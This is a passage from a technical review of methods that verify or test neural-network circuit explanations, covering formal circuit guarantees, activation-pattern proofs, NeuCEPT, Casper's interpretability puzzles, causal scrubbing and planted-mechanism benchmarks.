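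### Agreement under replacement

Fixing the excluded neurons at zero is an arbitrary choice, as the ablation experiments showed. The paper's second guarantee keeps the image fixed but lets the excluded neurons take any combination of activations that some image in the surrounding region produces. For every such combination, the circuit's score must stay within δ of the network's score on the original image.

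To check this, the paper again stacks the network and the circuit, but this time the circuit receives the original image while the network receives any image from the region. Extra connections copy the excluded neurons' activations from the network into the circuit.

These replacement values are close to the originals because they come from nearly identical images. Suppose neuron B's activation stays between 0.9 and 1.1 throughout the region around the example 3. Replacing it with any value in that range changes the score for "3" by at most 0.2, so a circuit can leave B out and still pass with a tolerance of 0.5. But setting B to zero changes the prediction to "5". Such a circuit may therefore leave out a neuron that is essential to the prediction if the neuron's activation barely varies within the region.

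### Four kinds of minimality

A search for a small circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, from the last layer back to the first. A part stays out if the verifier can prove the chosen guarantee without it, and otherwise goes back in. The search is greedy because it never revisits a removal, and the order of removal can affect which circuit it finds.

The result may not be the smallest circuit possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

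| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂. In this example, a circuit is faithful if its output equals x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
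|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is needed | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The full network needs v₁ but not v₆. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ alone means that nothing cancels v₃, but removing both leaves v₁, which is enough. The pair v₂ and v₄ also gives x₂, and neither works alone, but v₁ does the same job with one part. (The paper's own example of a merely quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅. Removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

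Here the greedy search removes v₆ and then stops because it cannot remove any other single part. It returns five parts when one would be enough.

One greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit when the check is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property because v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. The paper proves that a check combining both guarantees is monotonic under two conditions. The replacement region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images in the replacement region must be one that some single image there produces.

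The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. For example, two neurons that are exact copies always have equal activations, so combining the first neuron's activation on one image with the second's on another can give a pair that no image produces. The paper does not report whether its MNIST network meets the condition.

To look for the smallest circuit, the paper finds groups of neurons whose removal from the full network breaks the guarantee. If the check is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one neuron from each group, which sets a lower limit on the circuit's size. The paper tested this on 50 MNIST images, one at a time, with groups of up to three neurons, using thousands of verifier calls per image. Some greedy circuits matched the limit, so they are the smallest possible if the check is monotonic. Without monotonicity, the limit can be wrong. In the toy network, the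 method gives a lower limit of five parts, although v₁ alone is enough.

In one of these runs, the method returned an empty circuit. A circuit with no neurons of its own copies the score of a nearby image, so it passes whenever the network's scores for nearby images differ by no more than the tolerance. The paper excluded this case from its results, but it shows that a circuit can satisfy both guarantees without explaining anything.

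### Circuits on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and an accuracy of 95.2%. Including its ten outputs, it has 34 neurons, though the paper gives the number as 31 in some places. The CIFAR-10 network is a small ResNet with 72 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, which the search never tries to remove.

For each dataset, the researchers drew 100 batches of three correctly classified test images from the same class and looked for one circuit per batch. Each circuit therefore applies only to its three images and their near-copies, not to the whole class. In these near-copies, each pixel could differ from the original by up to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.015 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.01 is about two and a half steps on MNIST's 0-to-255 grey scale.

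They compared this search with a much faster one that checks only the three images themselves after each removal. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits found by the faster search also agreed with the network throughout the region.

| Data | Check after each removal | Average circuit size | Average time | Circuits with proven agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three images | 12.6 of 34 | 0.3 seconds | 19.2% |
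| MNIST | Proof for the region | 15.8 of 34 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three images | 16.5 of 72 | 0.2 seconds | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Proof for the region | 19.2 of 72 | 50 minutes | 100% |

Excluding the 1% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time, about four in five of the faster search's MNIST circuits failed, as did more than half of its CIFAR-10 circuits. A failure means that the two scores differ by more than 2.0 somewhere in the region, though the prediction may still be the same. The faster search keeps removing neurons as long as the difference on three images stays within the tolerance, so the difference is often close to the limit when the search ends, and a slight change in the pixels can push it over. Checking a few hundred random images from the region might have prevented many of these failures with little extra computation, but the paper does not try this.

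The failure rate also depends on how much of the network's output a circuit has to match. In another MNIST test, the correct class only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. The faster search's circuits then averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them passed. When all ten scores had to stay within a loose tolerance of 4.0 from the network's, only 6% passed. The circuits with a proof then averaged 28.1 neurons, which is most of the network.

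Enlarging the region had a similar effect. When pixels could change by up to 0.05, none of the MNIST circuits from the faster search passed, and the average size of the circuits with a proof grew to 28.8 neurons.

For the replacement guarantee, the researchers compared proofs with searches that set excluded neurons to zero or to their averages. The tolerance was 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

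| Data | Replacement during the search | Average circuit size | Circuits with proven agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Zero | 20.0 of 34 | 58.0% |
| MNIST | Average | 19.2 of 34 | 55.7% |
| MNIST | Any activations from the region | 17.0 of 34 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Zero | 65.1 of 72 | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 64.1 of 72 | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any activations from the region | 65.6 of 72 | 100% |

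On MNIST, the circuits with a proof were the smallest, probably because activations from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros or averages do. On CIFAR-10, the circuits with a proof kept 91% of the filters, which hardly narrows down where the computation happens. Finding each one took 90 minutes on average. When testing the other circuits, the verifier timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and the percentages exclude those cases.

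None of these proofs covers what a neuron or filter detects. The paper examines this informally for one picture of a bird, altered slightly to mislead the network. The circuit with a proof contained a first-layer filter that the faster search had removed. Of the circuit's four first-layer filters, only this one responded strongly and positively below the bird, where much of the alteration was. The paper suggests that the filter may help to stabilise the circuit's score, but this hypothesis is based on one image, and the proof does not depend on it.

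### Changing the images behind a circuit

A circuit found from three images might have looked different if the analyst had chosen another three. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against small changes of this kind. They run a circuit search on many random subsets of the images and keep the neurons that appear in, say, more than 95% of runs. They exclude neurons absent from more than 95% of runs and leave the rest undecided.

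If each subset leaves out every image with a probability of 90%, a neuron that they keep will still appear in more than half of the runs after any five images are added, removed or swapped. The reason is that most subsets don't contain any of the changed images. The guarantee is statistical, because the researchers estimate these shares from a limited number of runs. (According to the paper's theorem, the decision about the neuron stays the same. But its share could fall from just above 95% to about 54%, which would make it undecided.)

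Anani and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet classifiers, which are far larger than the networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method scales because it only repeats an ordinary search. But it guarantees only that the list of neurons is stable, so a search that consistently picks the wrong neurons would also meet the guarantee.

### Regions defined by activation patterns

Regions around single images are tiny. Geng and colleagues found that even the two most similar MNIST images of the same digit differ by well over 0.05 in at least one pixel. A region that allows each pixel of a 3 to change by at most 0.01 therefore contains no other 3 from MNIST.

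Their class patterns define much larger regions, each containing every input that follows a digit's pattern. A pattern also makes a proof easier because it fixes in advance whether many neurons are on or off, leaving fewer cases to check.

Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. With the agreement level at 99%, they proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. This proof covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, or 84%. Proofs for the regions around training images would have covered none of them. They also proved that no input can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits.

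The pattern, described as "a candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1", is better understood as a partial definition of what this network labels as 1. It leaves out 176 of the 1s in the test set, and it would include a meaningless scribble that put the neurons in the required states.

A proof can also be limited to inputs that lie near a given image and follow a pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which a small change was known to alter the prediction. Among inputs that followed the 99% pattern, they proved that the prediction stayed the same for all seven images with pixel changes of up to 0.05, and for six with changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they tried to rule out only one wrong class per image, using patterns at 90% agreement, and succeeded for three of seven images with changes of up to 0.12. Stricter patterns make these proofs easier partly by excluding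 more inputs. If no input near the image followed the pattern, the proof would succeed automatically, so a larger permitted change does not necessarily mean the proof covers more realistic images.

Proofs about whole regions do not have to involve neurons. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) describes regions by relationships between input features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level.

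### How many neurons a guarantee needs

The 99% patterns specify the states of more than 700 of the network's 1,024 neurons. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these requirements are necessary for the proof. Their basic method removes one neuron's requirement at a time and uses Marabou to try to prove the label again. If the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes, the method restores the requirement.

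Dropping a requirement can only enlarge the region, so if the proof fails without a given requirement, it would also fail after more requirements were dropped. One pass is therefore enough to find a subset-minimal pattern, apart from any requirements that remain only because Marabou ran out of time. Testing the requirements in a different order might still produce a smaller pattern. A faster version of the method drops many randomly chosen requirements at once.

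| Digit | Pattern | Neurons specified | Test images covered | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 751 | 71.5% | 1 |
| 0 | One at a time | 480 | 98.8% | 751 |
| 0 | Random groups | 532 | 93.0% | 33 |
| 1 | Original | 745 | 70.1% | 1 |
| 1 | One at a time | 491 | 98.6% | 745 |
| 1 | Random groups | 559 | 93.7% | 27 |
| 4 | Original | 712 | 75.2% | 1 |
| 4 | One at a time | 506 | 97.5% | 712 |
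| 4 | Random groups | 562 | 93.6% | 25 |

The original pattern for 1 covers 70.1% of the test images in the 2024 paper but 84% in the 2022 paper, although the network and agreement level appear to be the same. The 2024 paper does not explain the difference. Even so, the improvement is large, and the shorter patterns cover nearly all the test images of these digits. But they still specify almost half of the network's neurons, so they do not provide a short list of neurons for the digit 1.

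A neuron can also affect the prediction without being in the shorter pattern. Suppose a later neuron can be on only when an earlier one is on. If the pattern requires the later neuron to be on, also requiring the earlier one is redundant, so the search can drop that requirement. But ablating the earlier neuron would switch the later one off, which could change the prediction.

VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, has 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers, too many for current verifiers to check, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which of them a pattern needs. They did this by looking for neurons whose states change when a slightly altered image misleads the network. Even on MNIST, where they do have proofs, they leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work.

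## Recovering a mechanism that is known in advance

Nobody knows in advance what the neurons of an ordinary trained network compute, so people can disagree about how to interpret even a proof about a circuit. Researchers can come close to knowing by planting a mechanism in a network, or by training the network on labels that follow a secret rule. They then check whether a method finds the mechanism or rule.

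### Critical neurons and groups of images

A network may give two images the same label through different mechanisms. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) show two pictures that an ImageNet classifier labels "goldfish", one of a single fish and one of a shoal, and ask whether the network processes them the same way. Their method, NeuCEPT, selects neurons that carry information about a class, then groups the images of that class by those neurons' activations. They treat each group as a set of images that the network classifies through a separate mechanism.

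In theory, the selection works backwards from the class score. In the last hidden layer, it picks the group of neurons with the most mutual information with the score. In the layer before, it picks the group with the most mutual information with the neurons just chosen, and so on back to the input. Finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable, and estimating the joint distribution of many neurons would take far too many images.

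NeuCEPT therefore compares every layer directly with the class score. It looks for the score's Markov blanket, the smallest group of neurons in the layer such that, once their activations are known, the rest of the layer adds no information about the score. In the four-neuron digit reader, the score for "3" is 0.5A + 2B + C − D, so the blanket is all four neurons. A fifth neuron with a weight of zero into "3" would be left out, even if it were active on every 3. But the blanket includes neuron A, which raises all ten scores equally and so cannot change the prediction.

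Vu and colleagues prove that each layer's blanket lies inside the group that the backward search would choose. The proof assumes that the blanket is unique, which fails when two neurons are exact copies, because either one makes the other uninformative. In practice, nearly every neuron in a last hidden layer has some weight into the score, so the true blanket could be the whole layer. The method returns only the neurons whose link to the score is strong enough to detect.

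It detects them with a statistical tool called Model-X knockoffs:

1. For each neuron, generate fake activations that relate to the other neurons as the real ones do, but have no link of their own to the class score.
2. Measure how much the real and the fake activations each help to predict the score, and subtract the second figure from the first to get W.
3. Find the smallest cut-off t at which (1 + number of neurons with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is no more than the permitted share of false choices.
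4. Keep the neurons with W ≥ t.

A neuron that adds nothing is as likely to score below its fake as above it, so the number of neurons that score well below their fakes estimates how many of those scoring well above did so by chance. If 20 neurons have a W of at least 0.3 and one has a W of −0.3 or less, the estimated share of false choices is 2/20, or 10%.

This is the "precision guarantee" in the paper's subtitle. Vu and colleagues set the precision between 0.90 and 0.98 for MNIST, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-10. At the lowest setting, the guarantee allows 60% of the chosen neurons to be wrong on average. It also assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the activations, which in practice must be estimated.

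### Ten digits inside an even-odd classifier

To test NeuCEPT, Vu and colleagues trained a LeNet to recognise all ten digits, replaced its ten outputs with two, and retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones. They expected this network to have five mechanisms for "odd", one for recognising each of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They trained another LeNet on the even-odd task from random weights, without the digit labels. For CIFAR-10 they did the same with a VGG11, training it first on the ten classes and then to tell animals from objects. They expected six mechanisms for animals and four for objects.

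They scored the groups of images by how well they matched the original labels:

entropy = average over images of log₂(1 / share of the image's group with the same original label)

The entropy is zero bits if every group contains images of only one digit. A group split evenly between 3s and 5s contributes 1 bit per image, and an even mixture of all five odd digits contributes 2.32 bits.

The comparison methods were Saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and GradientSHAP, which all score neurons by their contribution to the output on each image. Vu and colleagues took each method's top neurons and grouped the images the same way. They report the entropies only as plots, without numerical values.

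With NeuCEPT's neurons, the groups of even digits matched the original digits well, and the entropy was lowest with five groups. On CIFAR-10 the best number of groups was less clear. NeuCEPT consistently gave a lower entropy for the network with planted knowledge than for the ordinary one. With some of the other methods, the difference was close to zero in certain layers, so an analyst using them there would have missed the planted knowledge. Vu and colleagues also added noise to a layer while protecting the neurons each method had chosen, and in most cases the network stayed more accurate when they protected NeuCEPT's.

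A single run of NeuCEPT took two to three seconds on LeNet, compared with 15 to 80 seconds for the other methods. However, the reported results combine 50 runs, which together would take longer than any of those methods.

Finding the lowest entropy at five groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Splitting a group can never raise the entropy, so using more groups tends to lower it whatever the network does. Low entropy also shows only that the chosen neurons contain information about the digits, which the pixels contain too. The comparison with the ordinary network is more convincing because both networks processed the same images.

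But even that comparison doesn't show that the retrained LeNet uses the identity of the digit to decide between even and odd. The information could be left over from the earlier training and play no part in the new task. On CIFAR-10, Vu and colleagues froze the first six of nine convolutional layers to preserve the earlier knowledge, which makes it more likely to survive but doesn't make the network more likely to use it. If the LeNet has a separate mechanism for each odd digit, disabling the one for 3s should make the network classify 3s as even but still classify 7s as odd. For its noise tests, the paper reports accuracy for "even" and "odd" but not for single digits.

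### A secret rule for MNIST

Vu and colleagues designed both the method and the test. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticizes a similar practice in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, often pick the models and tasks they explain, so their successes may come from choosing easy cases. In February 2023, Casper therefore published two trained networks and challenged others to work out the secret rules behind their labels.

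One was a small convolutional network that sorted MNIST images into two classes of roughly equal size, with 95.58% accuracy on the test set. The hints were that the rule fits into one sentence and that a particular image of a handwritten 1 might help. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it.

They focused on the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. With only two classes, the prediction depends on the difference between two scores, so each neuron's two outgoing weights can be replaced by their difference. They then plotted every image by its first two principal components in this layer, which captured about 90% of the variation. The images formed a V, with those the network put in class 0 at the corner and those it put in class 1 along the two arms.

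Next, for each neuron, they generated an artificial image that would activate it strongly. Many of these images showed a 1 or its negative, and the same neurons accounted for most of the two arms. When they added the hint image to the plot, it landed at the far end of one arm. The most extreme MNIST image on the other arm was a 0, which didn't help. The inverted hint image, with ink and paper swapped, fitted that arm perfectly.

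After some trial and error they arrived at a formula:

score = sum over pixels of image × (hint − 0.5)

Ink raises an image's score where the hint has ink and lowers it where the hint is blank. A 1 in the right place scores high, and a digit with a lot of ink elsewhere scores low. The network assigns class 0 to images with scores in between, from about −17,300 to −7,800 (with pixel values up to 255 in the image and up to 1 in the hint). The formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

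Casper's actual rule used a different formula, the L1 distance from the hint image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Small and large distances meant class 1, and medium distances meant class 0. The two formulas are nearly equivalent. If every pixel of the hint is either 0 or 1 and the image uses the same scale,

L1 distance = total ink in the hint − 2 × score

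For example, a four-pixel hint of 0, 1, 1, 0 and an image of 0, 1, 0, 0 differ in one pixel, so the distance is 1. The score is 0.5, and 2 − 2 × 0.5 is also 1. MNIST digits have some grey pixels at their edges, so the match is close but not exact. A correct rule could not do much better than 96.2%, since the network itself followed the true rule on only 95.58% of the test images.

### What the 200 neurons do

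A person can find the rule without learning how the network applies it. One person did so by playing with the model and the hint, without examining the mechanism, and Casper regrets having given the hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, by contrast, assigned a role to every neuron in the layer: 48 detect similarity to the 1, 31 detect similarity to the inverted 1, and 121 do nothing useful. Every neuron with a noticeable effect pushes towards class 1, so the network outputs class 0 when neither set of detectors responds.

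Their first ablation set the inverted-1 detectors to zero. This should have moved some images out of class 1, but it moved almost all images into it. The detectors' resting contribution was below zero, so replacing it with zero acted like a partial detection. Their revised ablation therefore replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value on the dataset.

This time the results fitted the account. On the half of the images more similar to the 1, removing the 48 detectors cut agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, while removing the other 31 had hardly any effect. On the other half, the pattern reversed. If every image fell back to class 0, agreement would be about 50%, because the network had originally assigned about half of the images in each group to that class.

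### Causal scrubbing

The most demanding test was causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If a neuron responds only to one property of the image, as an analyst might believe, then replacing its activation with its activation on any other image with the same property should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the analyst's account allows at the same time and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

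Suppose the account of the digit reader is that neuron A doesn't matter and neuron B responds to 2s and 3s. On the example 3, we can then replace A's activation with its activation on a 7, which is zero, and B's with its activation on a 2, which is 1.0. The prediction is still "3". If the account were that B responds to curved strokes, we could replace B's activation with its activation on an 8, which is zero. The prediction would become "5", so the account would fail.

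Each swap is a resample ablation, limited to the images that the account allows. For the MNIST puzzle, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took replacement activations from the following images:

| Neurons | If the current image resembles the 1 | If it resembles neither | If it resembles the inverted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 detectors of the 1 | An image with nearly the same score | Any image that doesn't resemble the 1 | Any image that doesn't resemble the 1 |
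| 31 detectors of the inverted 1 | Any image that doesn't resemble the inverted 1 | Any image that doesn't resemble the inverted 1 | An image with nearly the same score |
| 121 unused neurons | Any image | Any image | Any image |

With all these swaps, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The figure dropped below 93% only when scores more than 1% apart could count as "nearly the same". Putting every image in one class would have matched only about half of the labels, so the account explains most of what the layer does, though not around 6% of the labels.

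For comparison, Redwood Research's own account of a small network that checks whether brackets balance preserved 72% to 88% of the network's performance, depending on how detailed the account was. The measure was different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. One of the method's authors later suggested in a comment that few people use it partly because it "makes your explanations look bad".

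A false account can still pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that should compute XOR but always returns the first of its two inputs, so it is wrong half the time. Suppose an analyst believes that it returns the second input. The swaps then keep the second input fixed and scramble the first. The program's error falls on some inputs and rises on others, but the average stays at one half, so the false account gets a perfect result.

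Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's measure is less vulnerable to this cancellation because it compares each label with the network's own label for the same image. In the XOR example, only half of the labels would match. But as Redwood Research acknowledges, no version of the test can distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset. A neuron that measures L1 distance and one that measures the solvers' score would pass equally well on images where the two formulas give the same ranking.

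### When the network has not learned the rule

Casper's other puzzle was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers below 113 and returned 0 or 1. The secret rule combined several inequalities with a remainder after division by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned two patterns over the grid of possible number pairs, and that it returned 1 roughly where both patterns were active. The network labelled 98.6% of pairs correctly before causal scrubbing and 94.1% after.

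Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could, because the network had largely memorised the shape of the answer and filled in the gaps between its training examples. They did not see this as a failure, since the original formula would not help anyone predict the network's behaviour. Casper accepted their account as a solution "with an asterisk" and took it as a warning against assuming that networks learn neat programs.

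Their argument is stronger on faithfulness, because the rule behind the training labels is only a guess at what the network computes. If methods were scored by whether they recover that rule, a good account of the transformer would have failed, and the person who guessed the MNIST rule from the hint would have passed. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) raises the same problem for image classifiers trained on artificial data, which may not learn the features their designers intended.

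### How realistic is a planted mechanism?

One way to be sure of the mechanism is to write it into the weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes a program that translates readable code into a working transformer without training. The result is unlike a trained network, and the paper advises treating success on such models as "a minimum bar". *InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, with 86 transformers trained to follow a known circuit but with more natural weights than Tracr's. This training does not always work. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 candidate cases, only eight passed the paper's check.

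The design of the network can also decide whether a method works. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained a new network on the labels from Casper's MNIST puzzle. Its hidden neurons multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a ReLU, which makes it possible to rewrite the difference between the class scores, leaving biases aside, as a sum of squares:

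score difference = λ₁(v₁ · image)² + λ₂(v₂ · image)² + …

Each v is a pattern of pixels, v · image measures how well the image matches it, and λ is the pattern's importance. One pattern had a large positive λ, and the other λ values were close to zero. That pattern resembled the hint image, with positive values in some places and negative values in others. Squaring removes the sign of the match, so a strong match with either the 1 or its inverse gives a high score, as the rule requires. Pearce and colleagues read this from the weights without using any images or the hint, but their method does not work on Casper's original network.

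Researchers have studied the effect of the planting procedure most closely in language models. They often take a finished model, train it further on examples of one odd behaviour, and test whether a method can uncover that behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found obvious traces of this extra training in 33 such models and concluded that the traces were artificially strong.

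*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of planting the same behaviours in a model. Although the models were trained to show each behaviour about equally often, some were much easier to interpret than others. Mixing the behaviour into a normal stage of training often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards, and training a second model to imitate the first usually made it harder still. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) likewise finds that the training method affects what researchers conclude about their tools. It proposes checking that a model with a planted behaviour otherwise still behaves naturally.

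However, planted features are not always easy to find. A competition described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* used an image network with hidden triggers, which are features that make it give a wrong answer. Before the competition, people shown pictures from the best method picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

NeuCEPT's networks learned the ten classes in a separate stage before the main task, so the language-model results are a reason for caution. It would be useful to test whether NeuCEPT still outperforms the other methods when a network learns the classes in a different way, for example by training to recognize digits and to tell even from odd at the same time.
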